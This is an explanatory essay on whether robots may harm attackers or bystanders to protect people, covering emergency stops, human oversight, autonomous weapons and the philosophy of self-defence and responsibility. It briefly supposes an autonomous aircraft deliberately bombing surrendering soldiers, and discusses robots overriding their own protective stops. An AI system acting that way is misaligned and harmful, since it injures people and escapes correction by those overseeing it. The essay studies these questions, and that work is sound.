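# Robots that may harm some people to protect others, and the emergency switches that stop them

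## The question: robots, kinds of harm and the stop switch

Robots that work near people may be in the room when one person attacks another, or when someone lies unconscious in a fire. Sometimes the robot could protect a person only by hurting somebody. Whether people should allow that is a question for moral philosophy, law and safety engineering. Robots commonly carry a switch that halts them, but a switch that anyone can use may not be enough to make a robot's use of force safe. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) call the attack case robot self-defence, meaning that a robot uses force to protect a person in its care from an immediate physical threat when that person cannot safely retreat. They were thinking of robots with other jobs, such as care robots, cleaning robots and driverless cars, and knew of none in everyday use that could do this.

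In a hypothetical case, a care robot with wheels and two arms works in a woman's flat, where it fetches medicine and helps her out of her chair. One evening its camera shows a man on top of her and a knife between them. She cannot get free. The robot is two metres away, and the police would take minutes to arrive. This case follows the main scenario in Cooney and colleagues' paper, a fast and deadly attack in which the attacker and victim are pressed together.

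### What the robot could do

A robot can call for help without touching anyone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) argues that ordinary robots will need to be able to at least call for help, check life signs and bandage a wound, since a specialised rescue robot will not always be nearby. But a call helps only if somebody comes, and it can fail without anyone noticing. Cooney and colleagues report that in 2019 a woman pressed the emergency button on a security robot to report a fight, but the button was not connected to the police department. A robot's presence can also do harm if neighbours see a large machine beside a person in danger and assume it is handling the situation.

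The robot could also shout a warning, sound a siren or flash its lights, though in the flat a siren might startle the man into using the knife. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) simulated a robot that distracts a school shooter with loud noise, bright light and smoke. Its results suggest that the best interventions may be those that interrupt the attack by briefly shifting the shooter's attention. The researchers expect real noise and smoke to have similar effects. That is plausible for attention, but less certain for what a real attacker would do next. They also list ways such a robot could hurt people without touching them, such as reacting to a false alarm, giving students a false sense that they can escape, or getting in the way of first responders.

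Every other way of stepping in involves contact. The robot could slide an arm between the two people, but the arm might pin the woman or block her way out. It could push the man, but that might drive the knife into her. It could grab for the knife and cut either of them. Or it could injure him badly enough to stop him, say by breaking his wrist. Cooney and colleagues point out that robots have hard materials, sharp edges and batteries that could explode, so the robot might hurt the man more than he would have hurt the woman. It might also be too small or weak to help, and so injure him without making her any safer.

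If the robot has interpreted the scene correctly, doing nothing leaves the woman exposed to the knife attack. But the robot could be wrong. Cooney and colleagues name jokes, skits and play-fighting among the things a robot would have to tell apart from an attack. The man might also be wrestling the knife away from a woman who is trying to harm herself with it, in which case every forceful option risks injuring a person who was helping.

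### Asimov's First Law

The best-known statement of this conflict is in Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround", written in October 1941 and published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942. Under the first of the story's Three Laws of Robotics, a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a ...". The Second Law requires robots to obey people and the Third requires them to protect themselves, each only as far as the higher laws permit. Asimov traced the inaction clause to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, which mocks people who refrain from killing but see no need to try hard to keep others alive.

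In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel, but there is danger at the fuel pool, so it runs in circles, stuck between the order and its own safety. As *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells it, the robot breaks out of the loop only when a man deliberately walks towards the same danger, because the First Law puts protecting him above everything else. In the flat, by contrast, the First Law conflicts with itself.

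Suppose the ban on injuring and the ban on inaction both hold without exception. A robot in a flat can obey either ban on its own. It can always avoid injuring anyone by standing still (a car at speed can't, which is part of what makes crashes hard), and it can avoid inaction by doing whatever saves the woman. But if every act that would save her injures the man, the robot has to break one ban or the other, and better software can't change that. Reading "inaction" narrowly, so that a phone call counts as action, doesn't help much, because the robot could then comply by dialling a number while the man stabs her, and the ban would protect nobody. So at least one of the two bans must have exceptions.

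Asimov spent much of his career on possible repairs to his laws. In "Liar!" a robot that will hurt people whether it speaks or keeps silent breaks down. Robots in later stories weigh one harm against another and break the laws as little as they can. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), Asimov deletes the inaction clause and points out that a robot could then drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and choose not to catch it. He later added a "Zeroth Law", which *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) dates to 1985. It puts humanity above any individual, so a robot may injure one person if humanity would otherwise come to harm.

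These repairs now matter outside fiction. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because nobody could program a rule written in English. Language models have since made it possible to steer a robot with such rules. *AutoRT* (2024), a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose tasks for office robots, adopted the First Law without the inaction clause, partly because the robots could do so little anyway. Its other rules bar both tasks that involve people and contact with sharp objects such as knives. These rules are sensible for a robot that tidies desks, but they are harder to defend for a care robot, because it would leave the man alone and not help the woman on the floor.

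### Who gets hurt, and why

Anyone who wants an exception to the ban on robots injuring people has to state whom the robot may injure. Discussions often treat three cases as one, although they need different answers.

In the flat, the robot would hurt the man because he is threatening the woman. This is defensive harm, which is harm done to a person because they are the source of an unjust threat. The usual moral justification is that the attacker has become liable to harm, meaning that he has lost the right not to be harmed in that way through his own conduct.

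If the robot is in the stairwell instead, it can reach the woman in time only by barging past an elderly neighbour, who will fall and may break a hip. Hurting him would be lesser-evil harm, which is harm done to someone who threatens nobody, to spare others a much greater harm. The familiar example is the trolley problem, where a vehicle will kill five people unless it turns and kills one. Writers on robots use this example very often, but Cooney and colleagues explain why it fits the attack badly. In their version, the one person is standing where he should be and the five are not, so a vehicle that stays on course spares the person who has broken no rule, whereas a care robot that does nothing abandons the person who is in the right.

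Harm to the person the robot is rescuing is different again. Suppose there is no attacker, but the flat is full of smoke, and the robot dislocates the unconscious woman's shoulder while dragging her downstairs by her arms. The person injured is also the person who benefits, so the robot has not sacrificed anyone for someone else. The relevant questions are whether she would have agreed and whether a gentler way was available. An absolute ban on causing injury would forbid even this rescue, and it would also forbid surgery.

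An argument that works for one of these cases can fail for another. A casualty would gladly accept an injured shoulder to stay alive, but that doesn't justify breaking a neighbour's hip. Mistakes also have different consequences. A robot that misjudges the fire hurts the woman for nothing, while one that misjudges who is attacking whom injures the person it should have protected and helps the attacker. And a single movement can belong to all three cases. A shove that throws the man off the woman may crack her rib and send him into a child who has come to the door.

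### Who decides on the shove

People can be more or less directly involved in that decision. They are most involved when a person operates the robot, such as when an employee of the care company watches the camera feed and moves the arms from a desk. With a human in the loop, the robot's software picks a movement and a person must approve it before the arms move. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. People are least involved when they only authorise the robot's actions in advance. Months earlier, a manufacturer, a family or a legislature set the conditions under which the robot may use force, and nobody is watching on the night itself.

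The terms come largely from debates about weapons. The US defence department's directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). That definition covers weapons with or without a supervisor. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows that the hardware often doesn't determine which label applies. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target.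 A care company could likewise move its robots from one arrangement to another by changing a setting.

According to the public record, people have directed most of the force that robots have used on humans so far. Cooney and colleagues describe how police killed a gunman in 2016 with an explosive on a manually controlled robot, and how Israeli security used a remotely controlled machine gun to assassinate a nuclear scientist in 2020. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still says that humans initiate actions in current practice. The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

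There are possible exceptions, but they are hard to check. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator, though Just Security notes that the manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously. Ukrainian intelligence also described the V2U, a Russian munition of February 2025, as autonomous. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a given attack. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn refers to growing reports that militaries are already testing and deploying such weapons. "Most" is therefore a judgement about the known cases and may not hold for long.

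### Emergency stops, protective stops and remote commands

An emergency stop is a control, typically a red button, that a person uses to halt a machine when danger is present or imminent. In a protective stop, the machine's own safety sensors trigger the halt. The robots in *AutoRT* had both. They paused automatically when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and anyone could disengage them at once with a physical button. A supervisor also had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. A remote stop command, sent from a phone or a control room, differs from both because it depends on the network and on the software that receives it. Stops also differ in whether the motors keep their power afterwards, which is important when a robot is holding someone.

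*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, uses the term "intervention authority" for the question of who or what can modify, reject or replace a robot's action. It adds that detecting a danger prevents harm only if a timely intervention is physically possible. In the flat, the care company's employee might see everything on her screen but be too late to intervene.

The protective stop raises a different problem. A joint sensor registers a push against a struggling man much as it would an accidental collision, so an ordinary care robot would freeze just as it began to defend the woman. Cooney and colleagues accept that a defending robot might have to override such safety mechanisms. If its designers allow that, they remove the automatic check exactly when the robot is using force, and rely more on a person to press the emergency stop. A neighbour who runs in and presses it can end a hold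 that should never have started, but she can't undo an injury it has already caused, such as a broken wrist. If the man was the attacker after all, stopping the robot may also free the hand holding his knife.

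## When a person may harm some people to protect others

Suppose a neighbour, instead of a robot, walks in on the man with the knife. Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks she may hurt him to save the woman. Explaining why, and how much harm she may do, is harder. Philosophers have studied these questions mostly through invented cases, which are often bizarre but let them change one fact at a time.

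In *Self-Defense*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) separates a permission from an excuse. Someone with a permission has done nothing wrong, while someone with an excuse has acted wrongly but deserves less blame, or none. The difference matters for authorisation because, although people can excuse a neighbour who acted out of fear, it makes little sense to plan a wrong act and excuse it in advance.

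### The conditions for defending someone

In Thomson's opening case, a man who has long hated you drives a truck at you across a meadow and turns whenever you turn. You have an anti-tank gun. Thomson thinks you may blow up the truck and kill him, but only if several conditions hold.

The threat has to be unjust. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, Jeff McMahan (2005) counts a harm as unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. So a surgeon's knife is not an unjust threat to a patient who agreed to the operation. The driver also can't claim self-defence if he shoots at you to save himself from your gun. On Thomson's view, he lost his right not to be killed by you when he drove at you.

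The threat also has to be imminent. Cooney and colleagues refer to the "Caroline" test, under which people may strike first only when a threat is imminent and action is necessary. If the man had phoned to say he would come with a knife next week, the woman could go to the police, and nobody would be allowed to break his wrist today.

Necessity means that defenders may not use force they don't need. Thomson thinks that if you could stop the driver by waving the gun and shouting, you would have to do that, however wicked he is. Likewise, the neighbour may not hit the man if he would drop the knife when he heard her voice.

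Proportionality limits the harm a defender may do, even when nothing gentler would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a woman who can avoid a slap only by killing her attacker with a flamethrower, and who must therefore accept the slap. Thomson explains this limit by arguing that some rights are stronger than others. On her view, you may kill an attacker to keep your life, eyes or legs, but not your wallet or hat. She leaves open whether you may kill to keep your left foot.

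A defender may often do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens, but harm to anyone else is much harder to justify. If a man defends himself with a grenade that injures both his attacker and a passer-by, McMahan tests the attacker's injuries for narrow proportionality and the passer-by's for wide proportionality. The wide test requires the good achieved to exceed the harm by a large margin. A shove that throws the man with the knife into a child at the door would have to pass both tests.

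Finally, the person the defender hurts has to be liable to that harm. McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, that is a reason to kill him even when his death isn't needed to protect anyone, whereas liability gives no such reason. The neighbour therefore has to stop once the man drops the knife and gives up, even if he deserves worse. While he is liable, he has no complaint against her, no claim to compensation and no right to fight back.

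Thomson thinks it matters little that the neighbour is defending somebody else. If the woman may use force because the man would otherwise violate her right not to be killed, anyone else may use force for the same reason. Thomson makes an exception for meddling, since people sometimes have a claim to handle their own conflicts, but this exception covers only conflicts much less serious than a threat to someone's life.

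Other philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, argue that people may also give extra weight to their own survival, or to that of people close to them. That would give the woman or her sister a justification that a stranger lacks. Thomson objects that a man nobody loves would then be harder to defend than a charming one. She also asks why such a permission would not let a starving person eat a baby. Supporters of the permission have proposed limits, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their conclusions still often conflict with common intuitions.

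### Attackers who are not to blame

The man with the knife might be delusional, or someone might have drugged him. Thomson changes the truck case so that a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily mad. She thinks you may still kill him. In her next case, the man who endangers you is neither at fault nor acting. A villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff towards the deck where you are lying. If he lands on you, you will die and he will live. You can save yourself only by shifting an awning, which will send him onto the road below. Thomson thinks you may do that too.

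She argues that you have a right not to be killed by the falling man, and that he will violate it unless you kill him, even though he is not at fault and is not doing anything. She concludes that he has no right not to be killed by you. A bystander is not about to violate anyone's right, so the bystander still has a right not to be killed.

McMahan rejects the claim that the falling man would violate your right. He argues that a boulder or a tiger can kill you but can't violate your rights, because it can't have moral duties, and that a man in mid-air has no more control than the boulder. Thomson's defenders can reply that the man, unlike the boulder, is a moral agent, and that people can fail in their duties without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend. This reply answers the comparison with a boulder, but Helen Frowe raises another problem. Someone who maliciously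 blocks your way out of a fire seems liable to harm. If neither fault nor action matters to liability, someone who blocks it innocently should be liable too, but Thomson says you may not knock an innocent person off a bridge to escape.

McMahan holds that a person is liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an action that was not in fact justified, even if they are not to blame. He imagines a man whose car breaks down in a storm near a house. The frightened resident mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. Her mistake may be reasonable, but she is responsible for the attack and therefore liable. McMahan thinks the same of a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, since drivers know that driving carries a small risk to others. But if a villain has secretly wired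 a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable for pressing "send", because he could not have foreseen the danger.

Thomson and McMahan both think the pedestrian may kill the driver, for different reasons, but they disagree about the falling man. Readers can miss this disagreement because the two use "innocent threat" differently. Thomson calls the falling man an "innocent threat", while McMahan calls him a "nonresponsible threat" and uses "innocent threat" for people like the driver, who act voluntarily but without blame.

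The driver is a difficult case for McMahan. Critics say that choosing to drive is too slight a reason to lose the right to life, and that the pedestrian also knew that walking beside a road carries risks. McMahan agrees that the moral difference between the two is small, but argues that one of them has to suffer all the harm, and it is fairer for that to be the person who created the danger. Harm can often be shared, though, and he accepts that the pedestrian might then have to put up with a minor injury rather than kill the driver. On his account liability comes in degrees, so a defender may use less force against a less responsible attacker.

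If the man in the flat is delusional and only killing him would save the woman, Thomson would let the neighbour kill him. On McMahan's account, if the man is not responsible for his actions, he has kept his right not to be killed, and saving one life is not enough to override it. The disagreement matters much less if the neighbour could save the woman by breaking the man's wrist, because even if the man has kept all his rights, a broken wrist is a far smaller harm than a death.

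McMahan's example of the frightened resident also shows how a mistaken defender can become an attacker. If the man is wrestling the knife away from a woman who is trying to harm herself, and the neighbour attacks him with a kitchen knife, the neighbour poses an unjust threat. He may defend himself even if her mistake was reasonable. Neither philosopher gives much guidance for a defender who is unsure before acting. Thomson explicitly leaves open what to do when an attacker will only probably cause harm, as is the case in most real attacks.

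### Harming someone who threatens nobody

The elderly neighbour on the stairs still has a right not to be hurt, so a rescuer who barges past her needs a lesser-evil justification. A small net benefit is not enough to justify hurting her, and many people think the rescuer would owe her compensation. Some philosophers think she is even permitted to resist the rescuer.

Thomson developed the standard trolley case in 1985 from one that Philippa Foot had published in 1967. A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson thinks the bystander may turn it to save five, but not to save just one. Even five lives don't always justify killing one person, since five starving people may not kill and eat a neighbour's baby. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path.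 Many people who would turn the trolley refuse to push him, although both acts kill one person to save five.

Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it in these cases. Someone who stands back allows five deaths, while someone who turns the trolley causes one. If causing one death were always worse than allowing any number of deaths, it would be wrong to turn the trolley. People who accept the distinction but think it is permissible to turn the trolley therefore have to treat causing harm as harder to justify than allowing it, but not as forbidden.

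The main objection is that allowing harm can be just as bad as doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sally, who lets Jimmy drown because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. She seems hardly better than someone who pushes him under for the same reason. But suppose Sally could save Jimmy only by losing a finger to piranhas. Many people would say she may refuse, yet nobody thinks she may drown him to keep the finger. So the distinction is real, but it doesn't excuse someone who could have helped with little sacrifice. It can also be hard to apply. McMahan replaced Thomson's awning with an umbrella that impales the falling man, because on some accounts moving the awning would count only as letting him die.

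The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect fits the footbridge case better. Under the doctrine of double effect, people may cause harm for the sake of a proportionate good, as long as they do not intend the harm as a means to it. Turning the trolley would save the five even if the workman were not on the side track, but the footbridge plan works only if the heavy man's body stops the trolley.

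Thomson objects that an agent's intentions don't affect what he may do. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on which building he means to destroy. She also describes Alfred, who gives his dying wife what he believes is poison but is in fact the only cure. His intention is wicked, but he may give it to her because she needs it to live.

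Defenders of the distinction could drop intention and ask only whether the plan depends on the victim. Thomson doubts that this helps. She imagines a track worker who can escape a train by pulling a colleague out of an alcove, crushing him inside it, or shoving him onto the track to stop the train. Only the shove uses him as a means, but she thinks all three are equally bad. However, each act kills one person to save one, which is wrong whether or not it uses him, so these cases can't settle whether using someone matters when five lives are at stake. Her stronger point is that a rule about means cannot explain why killing one person can be permissible to save five but not to save one. That seems right, though it shows only that the rule is incomplete. The amount of good could determine whether there is a case for harming anyone, and using a person as a means could raise the amount required.

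### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

In January 2005 Germany adopted a law that allowed its armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. It was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The law set strict conditions, much like those for defending a person. The air force first had to try to warn and reroute the aircraft, and could then force it to land or fire warning shots. It could shoot the aircraft down only if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague acting as deputy, could give the order.

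Six people who often flew challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void, partly because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in disaster relief. The court also held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity, which forbids the state to turn a person into "a mere object of the state". The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect every life from attack, but held that this duty does not override the dignity of the people on board. It did not object on these grounds to shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers, or nobody. This distinction is close to the one between defensive and lesser-evil harm.

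The most natural objection is that the passengers will die within minutes whatever the air force does, so holding fire saves none of them and leads to deaths on the ground. The court answered that dignity does not depend on how long a person can expect to live. That rules out arguing that the passengers' last minutes are worth less, but a critic can accept it and still ask who benefits when the air force holds fire.

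A better reply is that an official who orders a shoot-down can't know that the people on board are doomed. In Frankfurt it took about half an hour to establish that the pilot was a confused man acting alone, and he then landed and did not resist arrest. The fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September crashed short of any target, possibly because its passengers intervened.

If the case assumes certainty, however, the ruling is stricter than the lesser-evil principle that lets a bystander turn the trolley. The passengers' deaths would be a side effect, since shooting down the aircraft would work just as well if it carried no passengers. The ruling is easier to defend as a limit on what a state may authorise in advance. Whether to excuse a pilot who fires anyway is a separate question.

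A decision made in advance can also be a reason to harm a few people to save more. In 1990 Thomson argued that six people may all improve their chances of survival if they decide beforehand to turn any trolley that threatens five of them onto the sixth. A government might defend a shoot-down law in the same way. But the six accept their rule on equal terms, whereas frequent flyers are more likely than other people to be on the aircraft. The court also rejected the idea that passengers consent to such a sacrifice by boarding.

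### Why defending a victim differs from the trolley problem

Cooney and colleagues list three differences between robot self-defence and the trolley problem. One is which moral theory gives a clear answer. In their trolley case, duty-based theories forbid sacrificing the one person who is standing where he should be, while outcome-based theories usually favour saving the five. In an attack, duty-based theories clearly favour the victim, but the outcome is uncertain.

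Another difference is that doing nothing abandons the victim of an attack, but not the one person in their trolley case. The remaining difference is practical. Driverless cars exist, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that they will ever face a trolley dilemma, because human drivers never seem to face one. Robots that defend people aren't used in daily life, but fights are common. Cooney and colleagues cite a study in which about 80% of children aged 7 to 15 had witnessed a fight.

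The contrast over inaction depends on the paper's version of the trolley case, in which the five have broken a rule. In the standard version, all six people are innocent. In both versions, a more basic difference is that the attacker may be liable to harm and the workman is not. How often fights happen affects whether the subject deserves attention, but not what a person may do in a fight.

Cooney and colleagues test the comparison with a case of five attackers and one victim. They conclude that a larger gang makes helping more desirable because it leaves the victim more outmatched, even though a simple count of people harmed might favor letting the five carry on. Liability supports a similar answer. Frances Kamm argues that a defender should compare the threatened wrong with the harm to each attacker separately, so a permission to injure one can extend to all five. Many people still think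 there must be a limit to how many attackers a defender may kill to save one person, especially if some of them are barely to blame, but philosophers have struggled to justify such a limit. In practice, the problem is smaller because a defender may do only as much harm as is necessary. If the gang would run once two of them were hurt, the defender may not hurt the other three.

The comparison is less clear when the victim provoked the attack. If the woman had only insulted the man, she would keep her right not to be stabbed, and the neighbour could still defend her. The insult might make the man less blameworthy, and on McMahan's view he would then be liable to less harm. Quong disagrees, because he thinks liability depends on the importance of the right under threat, not on the attacker's guilt. If the woman had instead pointed a realistic fake gun at the man and shouted that he was about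 to die, the neighbour could no longer treat her as simply the victim, because several philosophers hold that someone who fakes a deadly threat is liable to defensive force.

In a fight with no clear aggressor, it may be wrong for an outsider to injure either person to protect the other. If two men agreed to a fist fight, the punches they consented to are not an unjust threat to either man. If each reasonably but wrongly believed that the other was attacking him, each is responsible for a threat to the other, and neither has a better claim to help. McMahan reaches a similar conclusion about a bomber pilot in a just war whose justified raid would kill civilians in a neutral country. He thinks that the pilot may attack, the civilians may shoot him down to save themselves, and outsiders may help neither side. An outsider may still pull two brawlers apart if that is unlikely to injure either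 man. If one man then gives up and the other keeps hitting him, the man still hitting is now the clear aggressor, and the outsider may use force against him.

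## Whether a machine may be given the same permission

If the neighbour may break the man's wrist to save the woman, the robot might be permitted to do the same, since the injury and the rescue would be identical. But a robot has no duties and no fear, and nobody can sensibly punish it. Philosophers disagree about which of these differences matter. Most of them have written about weapons and driverless cars, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a robot that fetches medicine.

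The philosopher Linda Eggert uses the term "autonomised harming" for cases in which an algorithm, not a person, decides whether to harm someone and whom, because people chose earlier to let it. The term does not cover an employee who moves the robot's arms by remote control from a desk. The ordinary conditions for defending someone apply to her as they do to the neighbour.

### Whether the robot must grasp moral reasons

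Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they first argue that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement, because people would have to write that judgement down as a complete list of principles, which they cannot do.

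John McDowell lends support to the claim that no list would be complete, because he thought any moral code, however subtle, would sometimes give an answer that seemed wrong. "Restrain anyone who holds a blade against another person" is usually a good rule, but it gives the wrong answer when the woman's son is cutting a splinter out of her hand. The other premise is weaker because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, without anyone spelling them out. The language models that now steer some robots learn in roughly this way. The lack of a complete code therefore no longer shows that they can't have moral judgement, though learning this way doesn't show that they have it.

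Even if machines never acquire moral judgement, they might still behave better than people who have it. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example of a soldier who knows when an attack is justified but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that understands nothing but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier over the machine would mean four times as many wrongful attacks.

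Purves and colleagues reply that the machine would still not act for the right reasons. They compare deploying it to sending large numbers of sociopaths to war as a matter of policy, which they expect readers to find troubling. But they accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes. They also accept the awkward consequence that their objection applies to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary one, because only the former selects whom to kill.

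*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) responds to the objection by arguing that it is better to deploy a machine that cannot act for a bad reason than a person who probably won't. Soldiers often act for good reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, and some kill out of hatred. Thomson's example of Alfred, who gives his wife the cure while believing it is poison, also counts against Purves and colleagues. If, as the example suggests, an agent's reasons don't affect what he may do, a robot's lack of reasons shouldn't affect what it may do. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human soldier does the killing.

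Eggert's explanation depends on a capacity she calls moral receptiveness, rather than on the motive behind a particular act. Moral receptiveness is the ability to perceive moral features as moral, to reason about how they interact (including in situations nobody has prepared for), and to want to get the decision right. Someone who has this capacity is troubled by a choice between two people's lives, and Eggert thinks they ought to be. In her view, people owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents who can want to do the right thing. This is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. Some people lack moral receptiveness, but she replies that this only means that fewer people should make such decisions.

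The comparison with the judge is persuasive partly because a psychopath might abuse the position, which is a worry about results, and partly because a judge has time to deliberate. A neighbour who has two seconds to react to a knife does very little moral reasoning, and most of the reasoning about a robot's response would happen earlier, among the people who authorise it. Eggert thinks moral receptiveness matters most in judgements about justice and in cases that sacrifice an innocent person's rights, and she doesn't claim that it always matters. Her objection therefore applies more strongly to harming the elderly neighbour on the stairs than to harming the man with the knife.

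### An agent that has no duties

The neighbour may defend the woman because she has a right not to be stabbed and the man has a matching duty not to stab her. A robot has neither rights nor duties in the usual sense. Eggert calls this "agency without duties", and it makes the robot's mistakes hard to describe. Suppose the robot breaks the wrist of a man who was taking the knife from a woman trying to harm herself. He had a right not to suffer that injury. But if violating a right means breaching a duty, and the robot had no duty to breach, it isn't clear that anyone violated his right.

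When a robot injures someone, the obvious explanation is that its maker, or whoever switched it on, breached a duty to that person. Eggert considers three possibilities for cases where the robot acted so independently that no human failure explains the injury.

On the bad luck approach, the man is like someone struck by lightning. Eggert finds this inadequate because the man seems to have been wronged and to have a claim to compensation, which lightning victims don't have against anyone. His case falls somewhere between being hit by a reckless driver and being hit by a trolley that the wind set moving.

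The Thomsonian approach drops the link between rights and duties. Thomson thought that a man falling towards you would violate your right not to be killed, even though he is doing nothing. If so, a robot could violate rights too, and its victims would have a stronger claim to compensation. But McMahan's objection about boulders and tigers is harder to answer for a robot because a robot, unlike the falling man, is not a moral agent. Eggert suspects that the approach would need a new category of agent that can violate duties but can't knowingly fulfil them.

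The moral room approach is to build robots that act as though they had duties. Its name comes from a variant of John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person in a room produces moral decisions by looking them up in a rulebook. Eggert objects that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it and deliberately rejecting the alternatives. This seems right, but if a robot avoids breaking a man's wrist because it follows its rulebook, he has little reason to complain. The more serious weakness is that the approach leaves open who wronged him if the robot breaks his wrist anyway.

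All this depends on Eggert's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that the machine's agency is really its own. If people trained the care robot, set its conditions for using force and put it in the flat, they exposed every visitor to the risk of a mistake. The injured man can complain to them, even if he can't point to a particular error.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Sparrow thinks there may be nobody it would be fair to blame for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify it. The attack would be a war crime if a person had carried it out.

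The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. A court cannot sensibly punish the machine either, because punishment requires suffering that would make people feel sympathy or, if the machine turned out to be innocent, remorse. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Taking that responsibility is the least that people owe to their enemies and to grieving relatives, who are entitled to know who killed and why. He concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

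He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. An adult who arms a child is responsible for what the child does with the weapon, just as someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible for the crash. Giving a dangerous task to an agent that isn't competent to do it is negligent, and the agent's partial independence doesn't excuse the people who gave it the task.

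This reply works well for robots that their owners know to be unfit, but less well for a robot that passed every reasonable test and then made a rare mistake. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap in blame here, but argue that such gaps are familiar from ordinary engineering. Suppose an engineer builds a bridge to the required standard, and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it and kills people. Nobody is to blame for the deaths, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. With a drug, the required standard might be that no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinates, so a single hallucination doesn't show whether the drug has met it. The company is still responsible for the harm, even if it is not blameworthy.

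On their account, the important question is whether the machine distributes risk fairly, and governments have a duty to set and enforce the standard. Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* likewise recommends technical reliability standards and legal rules for allocating responsibility instead of a ban. Fairness is a problem in the flat because the woman gains a protector, while her visitors bear most of the risk that it will mistake them for attackers. Drivers who cross a bridge, by contrast, benefit from it themselves.

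Another response is to make the robot answerable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot should be able to interpret and respond to human blame, since it will sometimes make mistakes. Blaming the robot might make it less likely to break another wrist, but this would be punishment in Sparrow's sense only if the robot could suffer, and it would not help the person whose wrist the robot had already broken.

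Eggert separates punishment from compensation. People must be morally responsible to be punished, but they can owe compensation for other reasons, such as having caused a harm or benefited from it. A care company could therefore owe the injured man money even if nobody deserved to go to prison. Users could also accept responsibility in advance, as people do when they sign a waiver, though she is unsure whether they would have a duty to. She doesn't think compensation settles everything, because it is better for the wrongdoer to put things right than for someone else merely to pay.

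Putting wrongs right can conflict with preventing harm. Suppose that human guards would wrongly injure twenty visitors a year and could be punished for it, while robots would wrongly injure five, with nobody to blame. Eggert thinks that accountability could decide the matter if the numbers were equal. But it seems to her "fetishistic" to choose twenty injuries over five so that there is someone to punish, because compensation and punishment matter only because people's rights matter. She doesn't say how much weight accountability should have. She also notes that the robots may injure some people who would have been safe with human guards.

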